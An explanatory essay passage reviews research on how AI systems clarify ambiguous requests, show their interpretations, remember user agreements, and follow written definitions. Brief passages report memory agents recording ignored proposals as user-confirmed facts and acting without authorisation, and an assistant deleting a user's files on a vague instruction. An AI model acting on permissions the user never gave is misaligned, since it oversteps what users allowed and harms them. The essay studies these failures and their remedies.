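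In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering experiment, another language model played the user, and the researchers gave it an intention to follow. A real user may not have a settled intention until they see a draft. The researchers' system also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useless by itself but leads to a better one.

### Training models to ask

A developer can also tell a model when to ask, without changing the model itself. Shaikh and colleagues predicted the user's next move, as they had when building their benchmark, Rifts, and used the prediction to decide when to add an instruction to ask for clarification or offer a follow-up. With these instructions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% on Rifts, while the models tested without them averaged 23%. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because a similar predictor had chosen the benchmark's requests.

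M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only the questions asked. The model then wrote a description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of the missing details that this description included.

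| Missing details recovered | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Without asking anything | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| With one question per missing detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

Training evidently improved the model's questions and not its guesses. The questions also grew by about 22 to 37 words and the answers by 7 to 10, depending on the version of the training and the patience of the simulated user. When the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the exchange, the advantage from training shrank to between 6 and 17 percentage points. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from fitting more into each exchange.

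The trained model was not as good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered fewer details. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might lose patience at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones.

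The study also included real people, unlike most work on this problem. In 456 sessions, 76 participants tried to get the system to reproduce photographs they could see. They wrote their own requests and stopped answering the system's questions whenever they liked. The trained model produced closer matches than the untrained one, asked fewer questions and took less time.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to ask useful questions from simulated users and then use the skill with people. But the participants had a photograph in front of them, so if the model asked whether the car was red, they could look. The son has nothing similar to check, and he may first think about what he wants when the model asks him. M R and colleagues also measured success by similarity to the photograph, and nothing comparable exists for his message.

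Training can also produce questions that don't help. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a model trained with one reward for deciding to ask when a request was ambiguous and another for the usefulness of the answer. When the researchers removed the reward for deciding to ask, the model asked less often and its failure rate roughly doubled. Often it wrote a question and then supplied a plausible answer itself without waiting for the user. At other times it only restated the request.

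In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), one method that asked questions before answering was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a system that never asked. A developer who only counts a model's questions could easily mistake the one that asked for the better system.

### Showing the interpretation

Clarifying questions can miss the meaning a user intends. If the interpretations a system generates for "loving" don't include something restrained, its questions won't cover that meaning. One alternative is to show the user how the system has interpreted the word and let the user change that interpretation.

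Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, illustrate the problem with a poster for a children's science camp. The client asks the designer, who could be a person or an AI system, to make it more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The designer adds bright colours, rounded lettering and cartoons, but the client had imagined bold shapes and much less text. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the client and designer know which poster they are talking about and who it is for.

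If the client replies "make it less childish", the designer may change the colours instead of the text, which was the problem. The client sees only the finished poster and has to work out from it what the designer misunderstood.

Subramonyam and colleagues call a person's understanding of a concept for a particular task a conceptual frame. It is the part of a conception that matters for the job at hand. Their definition has eight components, because it separates the values a feature could have from the value the person prefers. With those two combined, the components are:

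| Part of the frame | Example from the poster |
|---|---|
| Attributes, the features that matter | Colour, lettering, pictures, amount of text |
| Values, what each feature should be like | Bright, rounded, cartoon-like |
| Relations between features | Larger lettering may need more space around it |
| Constraints | Playful pictures must still be scientifically accurate |
| Preferred direction | More playful |
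| Importance | Readability matters more than novelty |
| Broader framing | A children's museum display, not a birthday invitation |

Two people can differ over an attribute, a value or the whole frame. The designer has left out the amount of text, an attribute the client cares about. If the designer had considered it but preferred three paragraphs to one line, the two would differ over its value, and a single remark could fix that. If the designer is thinking of a birthday invitation, several parts of the frame may have to change together.

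*Alignment Games* lists more than thirty "moves" for repairing such differences, grouped into three families. A client can add information about the situation, such as that people will see the poster from across a school hallway. They can suggest a different way of thinking about the job, such as comparing it to a museum display. Or they can edit the frame directly by adding "amount of text" to the list or moving readability to the top.

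The system can also state how it interprets a word so that the user can correct it. It might say that it has been taking "professional" to mean visually restrained, but that the user's examples suggest authority and clarity, and ask which matters more. For the son, the system could list "praise, strong emotion, several paragraphs" under "loving". He could delete all three and add "thanks for something practical" before the system started writing.

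Subramonyam and colleagues think the parties need only enough agreement for the task, not identical frames. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed the same standard for conversation. The client and designer can have quite different ideas of childhood as long as they agree about the poster.

*Alignment Games* presents a framework but doesn't test it with users. Instead, the paper applies the framework to problems that people had reported with three earlier systems. One system wrote quiz questions from textbook passages, and teachers found that it often missed what was important. Perhaps the system measured importance by how often a name appeared, while the teachers cared about causes and effects. The paper offers this only as a plausible explanation and acknowledges that its proposed repairs might not have worked.

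Researchers could give half the participants in a user test an ordinary chat window and the other half a window with an editable frame, then compare how long each group takes to get a result they accept. The group with the frame might well be slower, because reading and editing seven kinds of information about a short message to one's father could take longer than correcting two drafts.

The researchers would also have to check that the frame affects the output. A language model can write "understated, practical" in the frame and still produce a guiding star, because its description of its interpretation needn't match the process that generates the text. Subramonyam and colleagues accept this and treat the frame as a tool for working together, not as an account of what happens inside the model. A simple check would be to change one entry in the frame and see whether only that aspect of the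 draft changes.

### Remembering what was agreed

Many AI systems now save notes from one conversation and retrieve them in later ones, so once the son has explained about the tyres, he shouldn't have to explain again on Father's Day. But if the system misunderstood him, its notes can preserve the misunderstanding.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to decline all of a user's future cold sales pitches without asking each time. In one version, the user agrees, and in another, the user ignores the offer and changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. But if it recorded only "decline sales pitches", it can't tell whether the user agreed.

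The researchers built 160 scenarios like this and placed them in artificial conversation histories, each with 18 sessions spread over several months. They tested four language models with four memory systems. An agent scored a point for a matched pair of histories only if it acted in the one where the user had accepted the proposal and asked in the one where the user had ignored it. An agent that always acted would therefore score zero, even though half of its decisions would be right.

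The best combination of model and memory system averaged 0.23, below the 0.25 that an agent would average by tossing a coin to decide whether to act or ask. Some of the same memory systems scored about 0.75 on existing tests of keeping up with changes in what users say and prefer, so they were not generally poor.

Agents also had trouble with limits on when a user's preference applied. For example, someone who tells a model to leave declarations of love out of messages to his father still wants them in an anniversary card for his wife. In another set of scenarios, the user accepted a proposal for some situations but not others, and the agent had to act in one situation and ask in the other. The best score with a memory system was 0.38.

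A system may fail to write down the user's agreement, fail to retrieve it, or retrieve it and then ignore it. With a memory system called LangMem, 46% of the errors arose because the notes left out the relevant information. With another, A-Mem, 55% arose because the system didn't retrieve it. Better notes would solve only part of the problem, because even agents that could read the complete history scored no more than 0.14, and 71% of the errors occurred although the evidence was available.

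The assistant's suggestions could also end up in the notes as instructions from the user. The researchers examined two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept a proposal in memory that the user had ignored, they stored it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. If a model once suggested to the son that "in your family, loving means never mentioning feelings" and he didn't reply, it might later treat this as his own definition.

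Chen and colleagues' remedy is a ledger that records each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. Before taking an action with real consequences, the agent has to check the ledger and, if necessary, the original conversation. With LangMem, this had the following effect:

| Model | Score without ledger | Score with ledger | Unauthorised actions without ledger | Unauthorised actions with ledger |
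|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.17 | 0.36 | 30% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.21 | 0.51 | 44% | 8% |

The ledger prevented most of the unauthorised actions, but many decisions were still wrong. The ledger may also be harder to keep in real conversations, where people seldom say "I accept". In the WildChat conversations, users ignored 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41.3% only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if they had agreed. The agents treated implicit acceptance and no response in much the same way. An agent could ask the user to confirm every entry, but then the user would have to answer many more questions.

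Chen and colleagues tested whether an agent knew that a user had given it permission to act, not whether it understood the words of the agreement as the user did. The son and the model could both accept "keep it understated" and still differ over what counts as understated. A useful note would include the message he finally sent, since that example shows more of what he meant than the word "understated" does.

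### Writing definitions down

Survey interviewers improved people's answers by explaining what counted as furniture. Developers can similarly tell a model what they mean by the words in its instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents describing how their models should behave, and both documents depend on words whose meanings people dispute.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly relies on ordinary language. Anthropic expects the model to take words such as "good" and "ethical" in their normal sense. It explains that by "good values" it means care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". This explanation helps, but a reader who doesn't know what Anthropic means by "good" may be equally unsure what it means by "wisdom".

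Anthropic is more specific about some terms. In its summary of the constitution, it explains "broadly safe" as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI" during the current phase of development. In everyday speech, a safe machine is one unlikely to hurt anybody. Anthropic has chosen a narrower meaning for a particular purpose, much as Carnap recommended with explication. But its explanation of "broadly ethical" includes avoiding actions that are "inappropriate, dangerous, or harmful", and relies on the ordinary meanings of those words.

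OpenAI puts more emphasis on what the person giving an instruction intends. In its Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. A definition of "clean up" would hardly help, since people sometimes do mean deleting files. OpenAI tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". This is close to the rule for asking, because the loss from a wrong guess is very large when the assistant deletes files.

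The Model Spec itself can also be unclear. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the Spec's preamble should help resolve any ambiguity in how to apply it. Courts sometimes use the stated purpose of a law in the same way. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to exercise good judgement in new situations, models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

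A fixed definition makes the model's output easier to check. If the son writes "By loving, I mean that it thanks him for one specific thing, contains no superlatives and is under 60 words", he can quickly see whether the model has complied. If the definition takes him 10 minutes to write and saves 2 minutes on each message, he recovers the time after five messages. But the definition will work poorly when his father is seriously ill and a little more feeling would be welcome. A model that relied on the ordinary meaning of "loving" might adjust for the illness.

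Ordinary usage is more flexible, but it can't settle a case on which speakers disagree. For example, an instruction to avoid "harmful" advice doesn't specify whether helping a healthy adult fast for three days counts as harmful. Different models may give different answers, and so may the same model on different days. A developer who cares about that case has to add a rule or an example.

There is some evidence that models interpret written principles differently. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve models from four companies requests in which two reasonable values conflicted. The models' responses diverged considerably on tens of thousands of these requests, but this may be because their developers had trained them on different principles. The researchers also had several models judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, and the judges agreed only moderately. They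 all had the same document, so at least some of the disagreement was probably about what it required.

People might not have agreed much more than the models did. Lawyers argue even over statutes that experts drafted carefully. To find out how much of the disagreement is specific to models, researchers would need human judges to apply the same passages to the same responses.

### Teaching a model a new word

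A developer could use a new word instead of defining "loving", which would avoid that word's associations. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), John Hewitt and colleagues added an invented word to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on examples of the quality they wanted the word to stand for. Training changed only the numbers in the model that represent the new word.

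The new words could control qualities such as the length of an answer or how flattering it was. Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model to explain its new words in English, then replaced a new word in a request with its explanation to see whether the effect was the same. Sometimes it was, even though the explanation contained a word that seemed to people unrelated to the quality. They called such words "machine-only synonyms". A person reading the explanation would have formed the wrong idea of what the new word did.

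In principle, the son could collect messages he would send and messages he wouldn't, and have a word trained to mean "loving, as in our family". This would change the word's operational semantics without anyone having to put the difference into words. But he would need many examples and access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't usually give to the public. The word might also pick up something else his examples had in common, such as being about cars.

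A word for "loving" is also harder to test than a word for "short", because anyone can count the words in an answer, but only the son can say whether a message sounds like something he would write to his father.

### Choosing a remedy

These methods have very different kinds of support, and they place the work on different people:

| Remedy | Strongest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | 76 people got closer matches to a picture from a model trained to ask | The user has to stop and answer |
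| Showing the interpretation | Worked examples, but no user test | The user has to read and edit it |
| Remembering agreements | Better decisions in artificial conversation histories | Someone has to confirm and update the record, and a wrong entry causes repeated mistakes |
| Writing a definition | Better answers from people in survey interviews | Someone has to write it and foresee difficult cases |
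| Training a new word | Control over qualities such as length | Examples and access to the model |

Questions and examples also help with different failures. A question is most useful when the model can predict what most people mean by "loving" but not what the son means. It is less useful when the model interprets "loving" in an unusual way, because the model may misinterpret the answer too. If the son says "warm but not over the top", a model that treats calling someone a guiding star as moderate praise will still get the message wrong. Showing the model a message he likes would work better.

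If the model interprets his request correctly but still writes effusively because of its training, further explanation may help very little. An editable frame could at least reveal the problem, because he would see "understated" in the frame and a guiding star in the draft. The developer might then have to change the training or have a second model check each draft against the frame.

For a short message that the son will read before sending, the model can often skip the question and write two brief drafts, one effusive and one restrained. Choosing between them takes him a few seconds and doesn't require him to define anything. The model can then record which one he chose and that it was for his father. If the model will send the message without showing him, it should ask first.
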